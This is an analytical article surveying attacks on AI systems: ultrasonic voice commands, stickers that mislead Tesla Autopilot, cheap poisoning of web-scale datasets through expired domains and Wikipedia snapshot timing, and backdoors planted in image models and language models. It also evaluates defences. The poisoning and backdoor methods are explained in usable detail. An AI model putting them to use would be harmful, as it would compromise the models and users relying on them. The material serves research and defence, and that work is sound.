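The part with the cosine lies around twice the ultrasonic frequency, so the filter removes it. The other part expands to ½ + m + ½m². The constant ½ carries no sound and ½m² is a distortion, but m is the spoken command, now at normal voice frequencies. The microphone has in effect decoded the command, and the assistant receives it as ordinary speech.

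Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device and seven speech-recognition systems, including Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Huawei's HiVoice. The attack could deliver commands to every device except the iPhone 6 Plus, which it could only wake up, and only from 2 cm away. The maximum range was 175 cm for an iPhone 4s and 165 cm for an Amazon Echo, but many devices responded only at much shorter distances, such as 10 cm for the navigation system of an Audi Q3. Among other things, the team put a phone into airplane mode and made an iPhone start a video call, which would let an attacker watch and listen.

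Siri also checks that the wake-up phrase "Hey Siri" is in the owner's voice. The researchers got past this check by trying 89 synthetic voices, 35 of which were close enough. They also spliced the phrase together from recordings of "he", "cake", "city" and "carry", so an attacker could build it from scraps of the owner's conversation. The "owner" in these trials was a synthetic voice from Google, so the success rates could be different for real people.

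Noise was a bigger obstacle. On an Apple Watch, the command "turn on airplane mode" succeeded every time against recorded office noise, 80 percent of the time against café noise and 30 percent against street noise. Most of the tests used laboratory equipment that produced 125 decibels at 10 cm. A portable version, made from a Samsung phone and less than $3 worth of parts, had a range of 27 cm. That would be enough to attack someone standing next to the attacker in a crowded lift, though a crowded train would probably be too loud.

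DolphinAttack hardly fits NIST's definition of an attack on AI, although it often appears in lists of such attacks, including Chinese lists, because the speech model transcribes the command correctly. Results varied widely between Apple devices running Siri but were similar on two identical iPhones, so the hardware mattered more than the model. Retraining the model to recognise speech better would not help. Zhang and colleagues recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound, and software that checks for traces left by decoding the ultrasound. Their detector classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but the sample was too small to prove much. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a later defence, EarArray, which relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. It detected 99.0 percent of the inaudible commands and usually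 identified the direction they came from.

### Stickers on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the best-known Chinese test on a car. The lab attacked the automatic wipers and lane recognition of a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. Both functions relied on cameras alone. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible for the car.

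The wipers were easier to attack. They are controlled by a neural network that estimates from a camera image how likely it is that the windscreen is wet. The team could not calculate the network's gradient, because Tesla had compiled parts of it into a form they could not read, and each query to the car took at least a second, which was too slow for the usual black-box methods. They instead used a search that needs no gradient, starting with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moving each one towards the best patterns found so far. This raised the rain score of a dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204, well above the level that starts the wipers, though the picture looked almost the same. An attacker cannot alter single pixels in the physical world, so the team put a television in front of the car and turned the wipers on by showing a computer-generated texture that looked a little like water.

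The team first tried to stop the software from recognising a lane. This worked only with patches that a driver would notice, so they concluded that the lane recognition was good. They then tried to make the software recognise a lane that didn't exist. Three tiny squares in a camera image were enough for it to do so with high confidence. Finally, the team put small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With Autosteer on, the car treated them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane.

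The team suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and half-hidden lane markings, which would make real lanes hard to hide but may also have made false ones easy to create. The car also followed the detected lane without checking whether it led into oncoming traffic, and the team thought such a check would have prevented the error. They described a single scene and gave no success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

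Tesla dismissed both attacks as unrealistic in replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings. It argued that no one drives with a television in front of the windscreen, and that a driver can always override Autopilot with the steering wheel or the brakes. The second argument is reasonable only when an attentive person is at the wheel. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* agreed that the test was outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles, although they thought it pointed to real safety concerns. Elon Musk called the research "solid work". The Register (2019) reported that Tesla seemed to have patched the flaws, but in its replies the company mentioned fixes only for a separate break-in that let the team steer the car with a gamepad.

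### Adversarial training and its price

If training on damaged lane markings makes a network better at handling them, then training on adversarial examples might do the same for attacks. That is the idea behind adversarial training, the most widely studied defence. It looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to each picture:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where no pixel changes by more than ε

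Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change. The training program attacks each batch of pictures using the model's current parameters, adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly, and repeats. A ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient calculations for each adjustment, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images partly because some useful clues are very faint. Suppose that photographs of one kind of road sign are on average two brightness levels redder than those of another. An ordinary classifier can use this difference to settle doubtful cases. An attacker who may change each pixel by eight levels can reverse the clue, so adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore it, which makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Other defences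 involve a similar trade-off. Kurakin and colleagues mention a simple type of network that strongly resists attacks on images of handwritten digits but reads normal digits much less accurately than a deep network.

How well adversarial training protects a model depends on the attack used in training. Li and colleagues wrote that it strengthens a model against one-step attacks but hardly helps against iterative ones, and that it also fails to stop one-step examples made on another model. Their description fits the early versions, which trained on one-step examples. Kurakin and colleagues reported that starting the training attack from a random point had largely solved the problem of models learning to resist only one attack, at least on small datasets. They were more worried about kinds of changes that the training never included. For example, a model that resists tiny changes to every pixel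 may still fail when someone makes large changes to the background, even if a person could easily recognise the picture.

Adversarial training can also make a model seem more secure than it is. Sometimes the model's gradients become useless to an attacker while the boundaries between labels barely move. An attack that relies on those gradients then fails, but an example made on another model still fools it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reduces this problem by training on adversarial examples from several other models as well. Dong and colleagues tested three classifiers trained this way, which they considered the most robust ImageNet models of the time. Examples made on Inception v3 alone fooled them in 8 to 15 percent of cases. With six source models, the success rate of the momentum attack rose to between 23 and 40 percent.

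One of these classifiers was the best baseline defence in the Google contest. It labelled 77.3 percent of the altered images correctly on average but only 1.9 percent in the worst case, probably because its developers had released the model after the first round, so the other teams could attack a copy directly.

These figures are for classifiers from 2017, and attacks have improved since. The attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) randomly transforms the image at each step so that it depends less on one exact view. Its average success rate was 73.0 percent against three of the contest's leading defences and three baseline models, compared with 66.4 percent for Tsinghua's winning attack.

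The momentum formula was still in use eight years later. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces the fixed size of each change with one that adapts as the attack proceeds, and applies this to the Tsinghua method and seven later momentum-based attacks. The adaptive versions generally had higher success rates than the originals. The developers claim that, to the best of their knowledge, their strongest version transfers better than any other attack of its type. This claim compares attacks on research models and doesn't measure the chance of fooling a car or face-recognition gate now on sale.

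## How little poisoned data is enough, and a Beijing proposal to filter it

In July 2023 Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who had helped to break the distillation defence in Huawei's white paper, warned the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai about data poisoning. He said that researchers used to see these attacks as "academic games", and that contaminating 0.1 percent of a dataset could compromise "the entire algorithm". The Star's *Google AI expert warns of ‘data poisoning’*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, paired the warning with a countermeasure from Li Changsheng, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The article's figure for the attack was too high, because Carlini's own experiment had worked with 400 times less poisoned data. The article also gave the countermeasure too much credit, since Li's paper was a survey of the field.

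### Buying a share of a dataset

For a long time poisoning looked impractical, because an attacker had no obvious way to get bad data into someone else's training set. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits often used in the late 1990s, had only 60,000 training images, few enough for people to check, but newer collections have up to five billion. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to guarantee that a developer would download the attacker's data.

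The first attack exploits the way maintainers publish large image datasets. Five billion pictures take up several hundred terabytes, and many are under copyright, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture. Each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses. The list never changes, but an attacker can search it for expired domains, buy some and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different pictures at the same address. The attack does not affect developers who downloaded the dataset before the attacker bought the domains.

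The table gives the share of each of five datasets that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The shares are minimums, and the last column converts them into numbers of images.

| Dataset | Year | Images listed | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
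| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 232,000 |

Old datasets have more dead addresses, so the attacker can buy a larger share of their images. But the same money buys far more images in big new datasets, and the number of images matters more than the share.

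The 0.1 percent reported in the press matches one figure in the paper, the share of COYO-700M that was for sale for less than $1,000 on the day the dataset was released. The paper's headline figure is lower, with $60 buying 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Both figures show how much an attacker could buy. To find out how much an attacker needs, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and used it to train a model that matches pictures with captions. The model mislabeled a target picture in 60 percent of cases. In a second test, also with 1,000 pictures, they tried to make a safety filter block a harmless image and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

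Both tests targeted particular pictures, a much narrower result than compromising "the entire algorithm". An attack may also cost more than $60. That sum would buy about 41,000 of LAION-400M's images, but the attacker can't edit the captions, which are part of the list, and so needs pictures whose captions already suit the attack. The team chose its 1,000 images from domains that would have cost $1,000 altogether.

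To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned, though it returned only an error message in place of each picture. It also searched for earlier attackers by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC-3M it found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. A search of a few thousand domains in LAION-400M found nothing malicious. In Shanghai, Carlini said that some threats had become "tangible" in the real world. He and his colleagues had shown that a web-scale dataset could be poisoned cheaply, but they knew of no real attack on one.

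Their second attack doesn't require buying anything. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and developers of language models often train on official snapshots of it. Wikipedia makes the English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot. But Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. An attacker can make an edit shortly before then, and the snapshot will keep it even after a volunteer corrects the live page. The researchers estimate that this could work for 6.5 percent of English articles, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale. The median for other languages was 8.2 percent. They couldn't get the records they needed for the Chinese edition.

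Checking cryptographic hashes is an effective but wasteful defense against bought domains. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a different string. If the maintainer publishes a hash of every picture, the developer's download program can discard any picture that no longer matches. Six datasets now come with hashes. In 2023, however, 2.9 million of CC-3M's pictures were still online and only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62 percent of the available pictures, presumably because websites had resized or recompressed most of them. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but attackers can design pictures to match those too. Hashes also don't help if a picture was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its hash.

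Wikipedia's problem is easier to fix. If the site held each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections trusted moderators made in that time, it would catch about 90 percent of the vandalism that editors eventually revert. Holding the snapshot for only five minutes would catch 50 percent.

### What the Beijing paper proposed

Hashes protect a list of pictures that someone has already checked, but they can't help a developer who collects new text from the open web. Li's countermeasure was meant to work there by examining the data itself. According to The Star, his team had introduced a technique called "member inference", in which an auxiliary algorithm first trains on the incoming data and compares the results to judge whether the data is reasonable. The developer can then remove harmful items before the real training starts.

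The paper is *Survey on Reverse-engineering Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Li, Wang and colleagues published in the Chinese *Journal of Software*. "Reverse engineering" here means working backwards from a trained model to its training data, its structure or its defects. The Beijing team's abstract describes a formal definition of the subject, a classification of the research and a review of progress in machine-learning security, but mentions no new filter. The press was probably describing a technique that the survey discusses, and neither the press article nor the abstract gives a detection rate for it.

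"Member inference" is almost certainly membership inference, which other Chinese researchers treat as an attack on the privacy of training data. In *Survey on Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attribute it to models memorizing some of their training data, including face images and medical records. The simplest version, a threshold on the loss, makes many mistakes because some items are easy for any model. For example, a well-lit photograph of a stop sign will have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it.

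Shadow models are one way around this. The attacker trains several models that resemble the target, choosing the training data and so knowing which items each model was trained on. The attacker then trains a small classifier to distinguish these models' responses to items in their training data from their responses to other items. Finally, the attacker queries the target model about the item in question and gives its response to the classifier. *Survey of Membership Inference Attacks for Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the known attacks by whether the attacker has a shadow model.

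None of this reveals whether an item is honest. A poisoned picture and a good one can both be members of a training set. To get a filter, a developer has to ask how much a model's answer on an item depends on having trained on that item. The Star doesn't explain which results Li's auxiliary algorithm would compare, but one workable score is

m(z) = L_out(z) − L_in(z)

Here z is an item with its label, L_out is the average loss on z for trial models trained without it, and L_in is the average for those trained with it. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the item's label. An ordinary item has a score near zero because the model learns the same thing from the rest of the data. If the label is false, the model can learn it only by memorising that item, so the score is high.

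These invented figures for a road-sign classifier show where such a filter would work and where it would fail:

| Training picture | p without it | p with it | Score m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign, labelled "stop" | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Stop sign, labelled "speed limit" | 0.01 | 0.60 | 4.09 |
| Stop sign half covered in snow, labelled "stop" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Stop sign with slight, deliberate changes, labelled "stop" | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
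| One of 250 stop signs with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit" | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A developer who discards everything with a score above 1 will remove the mislabelled stop sign, but also the snowy sign, which is correctly labelled and the kind of picture the classifier badly needs. A higher threshold would keep the snowy sign but also let through false labels that are easier to learn.

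The fourth picture is clean-label poison. A trial model finds it as easy as any other stop sign, so it passes.

The yellow squares are the most serious problem. If the developer leaves out one of these pictures, the trial model still learns from the other 249 that a yellow square means "speed limit", so each poisoned picture scores like a typical example of a common pattern. Leaving out all 250 at once would expose them, but the developer would first have to know which ones they are. Leaving out one website at a time might help, at least until the attacker spreads the pictures over several cheap domains.

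Testing the data also takes a lot of computing power. Testing each item separately would take one training run per item. A more efficient method is to train, say, 20 trial models on random halves of the data, so that about ten are trained on any given item and ten are not. That still takes ten times as much computing as training the real model once. Small trial models would need less, but they may not memorise the same items as a large one. According to The Star, Li's paper acknowledged that "reverse intelligence" tasks need more computing power than ordinary AI and perhaps a new architecture.

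The filter also conflicts with privacy protection, because developers defend against membership inference by preventing overfitting, compressing the model or disturbing its outputs, all of which weaken the signal the filter needs. They could get around this by letting the trial models overfit and then deleting them, but the trial models would be sensitive files until they were deleted. Such a filter could help to remove crude false labels from a moderately sized dataset, but it is a poor defence against a careful attacker.

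### The ministry's 0.01 percent

Two years after the Shanghai conference, the Ministry of State Security put its own number on the danger. In a WeChat article on 5 August 2025, it warned that even 0.01 percent of false text in the training data could increase a model's harmful output by 11.2 percent. Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, reports that the ministry cited "research", but names no study. The ministry was also worried about "recursive pollution", in which a model's false output ends up in the training data of later models. Its remedies were closer supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic cleaning of data. (It had political reasons for concern too.)

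The figure is hard to interpret without the study. If 10 of every 100 answers were harmful before the poisoning, an increase of 11.2 percent would make that about 11, while 11.2 percentage points would make it about 21. The effect might also depend on the size of the model, the subject of the false text and the definition of "harmful".

The most likely source of the ministry's figure is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Medicine* seven months before the warning. Both the paper and the figure concern false text and harmful answers. This evidence is only circumstantial, however, and the ministry applied its figure to AI in general.

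The study, by Alber and colleagues, came from the team of Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, New York University's medical centre. The team simulated an attack by putting false medical information into The Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to a summary by an American health agency, they found that even a small amount could produce models that put patients at risk. They compared the poisoned medical concepts with control concepts that they left alone. They also counted how often each concept occurred in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. Most of the mentions came from PubMed, a database of medical research.

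Judging by those counts, an overall percentage can mislead. Suppose an attacker adds 250 false articles about a medicine that appears in only 500 genuine ones. The false articles make up a third of the training articles about that medicine. If the attacker writes about blood pressure instead, and a million genuine articles mention it, the false share is 0.025 percent. Both attacks add the same amount of text to the same dataset, but the first is probably far more dangerous.

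Alber, Oermann and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of cleaning its training data. A program extracts each medical claim from an answer and looks for it in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. If the claim isn't there, the program flags the answer. This works regardless of how the error got into the model, so it would also catch honest mistakes. But someone has to keep the graph up to date, because the program would also flag correct claims about treatments too new to be in it. The method suits medicine, where experts have already written down many of the facts. It would be much harder to build a graph for political rumours or investment advice.

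Zou also interviewed Zhang Xi of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who cited a study in which 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73 percent. China Daily doesn't identify the study or give the number of genuine records, so the figure means little. Zhang also said that Chinese accounts for only 1.3 percent of the data in the world's large-model datasets. To make up for the shortage, developers in China use machine translations and synthetic text, which make the pollution worse. Scarcity could also make it easier to mislead a model on a subject that few people have written about in Chinese, just as a rare medicine is an easier target than blood pressure.

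### Why 250 documents can be enough

The percentages from Shanghai and from the ministry both rest on the assumption that an attacker needs proportionately more poisoned data to poison a larger dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and Carlini, by then at Anthropic, was a senior adviser.

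The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient ratio, though some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

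Souly and colleagues tested each model on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger. They measured the perplexity of the output, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack.

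Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which can offset the extra clean data. The clean text probably also does little to counteract the poison, because it doesn't contain the trigger and so doesn't teach the model what should follow it.

Other tests in the same study gave similar results. The team took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. It varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training batch made them somewhat less effective, possibly because fewer of the model's updates then included poisoned data. The team also planted backdoors during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.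 It taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, and the team saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

The difference between a fixed count and a fixed percentage is very large for the largest datasets. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the table uses that length to convert the ministry's 0.01 percent into documents and the 250 documents into a percentage. The last row is for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

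| Training text | 0.01 percent, in documents | 250 documents, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | about 710 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | about 15,500 | 0.00016% |
| 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V3) | about 881,000 | 0.0000028% |

Suppose first that an attacker needs to poison 0.01 percent of the training data. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the attacker must publish about 881,000 documents and get all of them into the dataset. If poisoned and clean documents have the same average length, the dataset contains about 8.8 billion documents. Inspectors who read 10,000 of these at random will find one poisoned document on average, and have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. An automatic filter that removes 99 percent of the poisoned documents forces the attacker to publish 88 million, which somebody would surely notice.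 Large datasets are fairly safe under this assumption, and sampling and ordinary cleaning work well.

If 250 documents are enough, the same inspectors have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of finding even one. They would have to read 24 million documents for a 50% chance. This is a problem for rules that rely on sampling, as some of China's do. The filter still helps, but the attacker can make up for it by publishing 25,000 documents instead of 250, which is not hard for someone with a text generator and a few domains.

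A developer therefore has to look for things other than the amount of bad text. It can screen every document for odd phrases that recur across unrelated websites, or limit how much text any new or recently sold domain can contribute. It can also test the finished model for hidden behaviour, on the assumption that some poison got through. Souly and colleagues think defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model.

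Sampling remains a sensible way to deal with the pollution that the MSS described, most of which is accidental. Rumours, spam and bad translations are common, so a modest sample will find them. The 250-document study does not refute the ministry's figure, because Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors. A false claim about a vaccine is mixed with a large amount of true text about the same vaccine, so its share of the total may well matter, whereas no such text counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger. The study therefore does not show that 250 articles can change what a model generally says about vaccines.

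Other attacks may require a different number of poisoned examples. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the team thinks that more complex ones, such as making an AI agent take a harmful action in a particular situation, may need more examples. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards, so the last row of the table is an extrapolation. Carlini and his colleagues trained on a single image dataset, in which 1,000 poisoned pictures made up 0.00025 percent of the total, so their experiment cannot show whether the number or the percentage matters.

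A bigger gap is that Souly and colleagues never carried out a complete attack. They poisoned their own training data and, in the main experiment, tested models without the further training that companies give a chatbot before release. When they trained the English-to-German model on more clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Earlier studies differ on how much protection later training gives. One found that gibberish backdoors survived safety training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though its larger models had trained on relatively little text. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but its researchers had planted them after the initial training.

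## Hidden backdoors and the defences built against them

An attacker can plant a backdoor without adding documents to a public dataset, because many firms let someone else train their models. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), working at New York University, first demonstrated the attack in *BadNets*. They considered two kinds of customer. One sends a contractor the design of a network and accepts the trained parameters if they do well enough on a private test set. The other downloads a trained model and adapts it to a new task.

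In principle the contractor could deliver two networks side by side. One would read road signs, the other would only check for a yellow sticker, and a final layer would output "speed limit" whenever the sticker was there. The customer would notice the extra network, so the contractor has to fit both jobs into the design that the customer ordered. Training on poisoned data does this without any special engineering, because the loss has two parts and training reduces both:

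L = (loss on clean pictures) + (loss on poisoned pictures)

Training fits a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" in the same way as any other example. This example is easy to learn because the sticker always looks the same, while real stop signs vary with light, distance and dirt. The customer's tests measure only the first part of the loss, which covers clean images. Gu and colleagues built a sign classifier with such a backdoor, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1 percent.

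The damage also survived retraining. When the team retrained a network with a backdoor for American signs on Swedish ones, it did 25 percent worse on average when the trigger was present. That test aimed to cause errors of any kind, which is easier than forcing a chosen label. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples. An adversarial example exploits a bug in a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor uses the network's intended ability to recognise a particular feature and treat it specially.

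### Triggers that differ from picture to picture

By 2020 there were several defences against backdoors whose trigger looks like a sticker. Neural Cleanse searches, for each label, for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to any picture. Making a model label all kinds of signs "speed limit" normally takes a large change, so if a patch the size of a sticker is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. STRIP lays other pictures over a suspicious one. The label of a clean picture soon changes, but a trigger keeps producing the same label. Fine-Pruning removes neurons, the network's small computing units, that stay inactive on clean pictures, on the theory that a simple trigger needs only a few neurons of its own.

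All three methods assume that every poisoned picture carries the same trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) had already hidden triggers from human inspectors and claimed to get past Neural Cleanse. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) targeted the assumption itself in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. They used a network from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside pictures, to hide a short text in each picture as faint noise. The noise depends on the picture, so no two poisoned pictures carry the same pattern. The model under attack learns to connect the hidden text with the attacker's label.

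Li and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of a set of 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack success rate was 99.5 percent, and clean accuracy was 85.5 percent, compared with 85.8 percent after normal training. They then tested the attack against six defences. Pruning 20 percent of the neurons in the last layer of image filters cut the success rate of an older attack with a fixed, faint trigger to below 10 percent, but the new attack's rate stayed above 95 percent. The defence Neural Cleanse reconstructed something close to the white square used in the older attacks, but it produced a meaningless pattern for the new one.

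The triggers were less specific to each picture than the title suggests. Li and colleagues took the noise made for one picture and added it to another. On ImageNet photographs this worked only 23.3 percent of the time, as expected if each trigger is specific to its picture, but on a set of celebrity faces it worked 98.1 percent of the time. They suggested that faces are so similar that the model had learned a feature the triggers share, which a defender might be able to find. The attacker also has to run each picture through the hiding network before the model sees it, so the attack is better suited to photographs uploaded to a website than to roadside signs.

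### Unlearning the poison

A defender who controls the training can look at how the model learns, whatever the trigger looks like. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues trained models on data poisoned by nine attacks and tracked the loss. (The lead author, Li Yige of Xidian University in Xi'an, is not the Li behind the picture-specific triggers.) The loss on poisoned pictures always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell faster for stronger attacks. Attackers need a trigger that a model learns easily, but this also makes the poisoned pictures easier to detect.

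Deleting the pictures with a low loss doesn't work, because some poisoned pictures keep a high loss and a few attacks succeed with as few as 50 poisoned pictures. Later in training, many clean pictures also have a low loss. Li and colleagues therefore widened the gap between clean and poisoned pictures by setting a threshold of 0.5 for the loss. Since the loss is −ln p, this corresponds to a probability of about 61 percent for the given label. Whenever the loss on a picture drops below the threshold, the program trains in the opposite direction to raise it again. The loss on clean pictures stays near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned ones drops too quickly to be held there.

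Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with 5,000 of them poisoned. After 20 passes, the program isolated the 500 pictures with the lowest loss. The table shows the precision that Li and colleagues measured for the BadNets attack, converted into numbers of pictures, with a random choice for comparison.

| How the 500 are chosen | Poisoned | Clean | Poisoned pictures left among the other 49,500 |
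|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 450 | 4,950 |
| Lowest loss, no floor | 130 | 370 | 4,870 |
| Lowest loss, floor at 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 4,500 |

Even a perfect selection leaves nine-tenths of the poison in place. When the team threw the 500 pictures away and trained a new model on the rest, the attack still succeeded every time. The isolated pictures are more useful as teaching material. In the last stage of training, the program minimises

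(average loss on the 49,500) − (average loss on the 500)

The minus sign makes the model worse at classifying the isolated pictures, so it unlearns the link between the trigger and the label. Because both terms are averages, the 500 isolated pictures have a total weight of 1, while the 4,500 poisoned pictures left behind have a total weight of only 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09. A small sample can therefore outweigh the remaining poisoned pictures. It also helps that all the poisoned pictures share the same link, so a model that unlearns it from some of them has unlearned it for all.

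| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small fixed pattern) | 100% | 3.04% | 85.43% | 86.11% |
| SIG (faint waves over the whole picture) | 99.46% | 0.09% | 84.16% | 88.27% |
| Blend (trigger mixed into the picture) | 100% | 16.23% | 84.51% | 84.06% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies) | 100% | 18.46% | 83.88% | 85.34% |
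| Average of ten attacks | 97.73% | 7.69% | 83.55% | 84.76% |

A model trained on purely clean data reached 89.12 percent accuracy, more than four points above the defended average, so Li and colleagues were too generous in claiming that their models did as well. The small gains in clean accuracy may also have little to do with the unlearning, because the team cropped, flipped and partly masked the training pictures for the defended models but not for the undefended ones. The defence does little harm when there is no backdoor, since accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when it unlearned 500 pictures from a clean dataset.

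The defence was weakest against triggers that blend into the picture or vary. An attack that combines ordinary features of existing pictures still succeeded 29.81 percent of the time. Li and colleagues thought blended triggers look too much like the natural flaws in clean pictures.

In contrastive learning, a model first learns from unlabelled pictures by working out which ones are altered versions of the same original. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that the isolation step worked far less well with this kind of training. The test used CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the pictures poisoned and 1 percent isolated. The defence caught 92.8 percent of the poisoned pictures (about 464 out of 500) in ordinary training with labels, but only 2.4 percent (about 12) in contrastive training. The contrastive model didn't learn the poisoned pictures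 noticeably faster than the rest, so low loss hardly helped to identify them.

Li and colleagues recognised that an attacker who knows about the floor could try to keep the loss on poisoned images high. They wrote that it was unclear how anyone could do this without controlling the training, and left the question for future work.

### A common test

Each of these papers compared its method with a few rivals that its own authors chose. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general problem in a field that resembles a "rapid arms race", in which new methods are quickly defeated or evaded. To address it, Wu, Chen and colleagues wrote shared code for 20 attacks and 32 defences and ran many of them against each other with the same models and data, and they report 11,492 pairings.

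Wu and colleagues score each defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and what it costs in clean accuracy (CA):

score = (drop in ASR − drop in CA + 1) / 2

Any negative drop counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. By this measure, the BadNets result for Anti-Backdoor Learning in the table above would score (0.9696 − 0 + 1)/2, or about 0.98. Wu and colleagues also measure how often the model gives the correct label when a trigger is present. A defence may stop a car from reading a stop sign as a speed limit but still leave it reading the sign as "no parking". Recovering the correct label was harder on datasets with more classes.

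Most of the defences easily removed BadNets, but the Blend attack, which is almost as old, remained difficult for most of them on all four datasets. Newer attacks are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, the largest and most varied of the datasets. This is a reason for caution about results that rest mainly on CIFAR-10 or road signs, including those of Anti-Backdoor Learning.

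Poisoning more of the training data can also weaken an attack. Against several defences that fine-tune the suspicious model on a small set of clean pictures, the success rate first rose with the share of poisoned data and then fell sharply. In one case that Wu and colleagues examined in detail, a model trained on 5 percent poisoned data already classified 99 percent of the clean pictures correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed it. With 10 percent poisoned, it classified only 92 percent correctly, and fine-tuning changed it enough to damage the backdoor. An attacker who expects this defence would therefore do better to poison less data. Against defences that filter out suspicious pictures, the success rate mostly kept rising, probably because more poisoned pictures slipped through.

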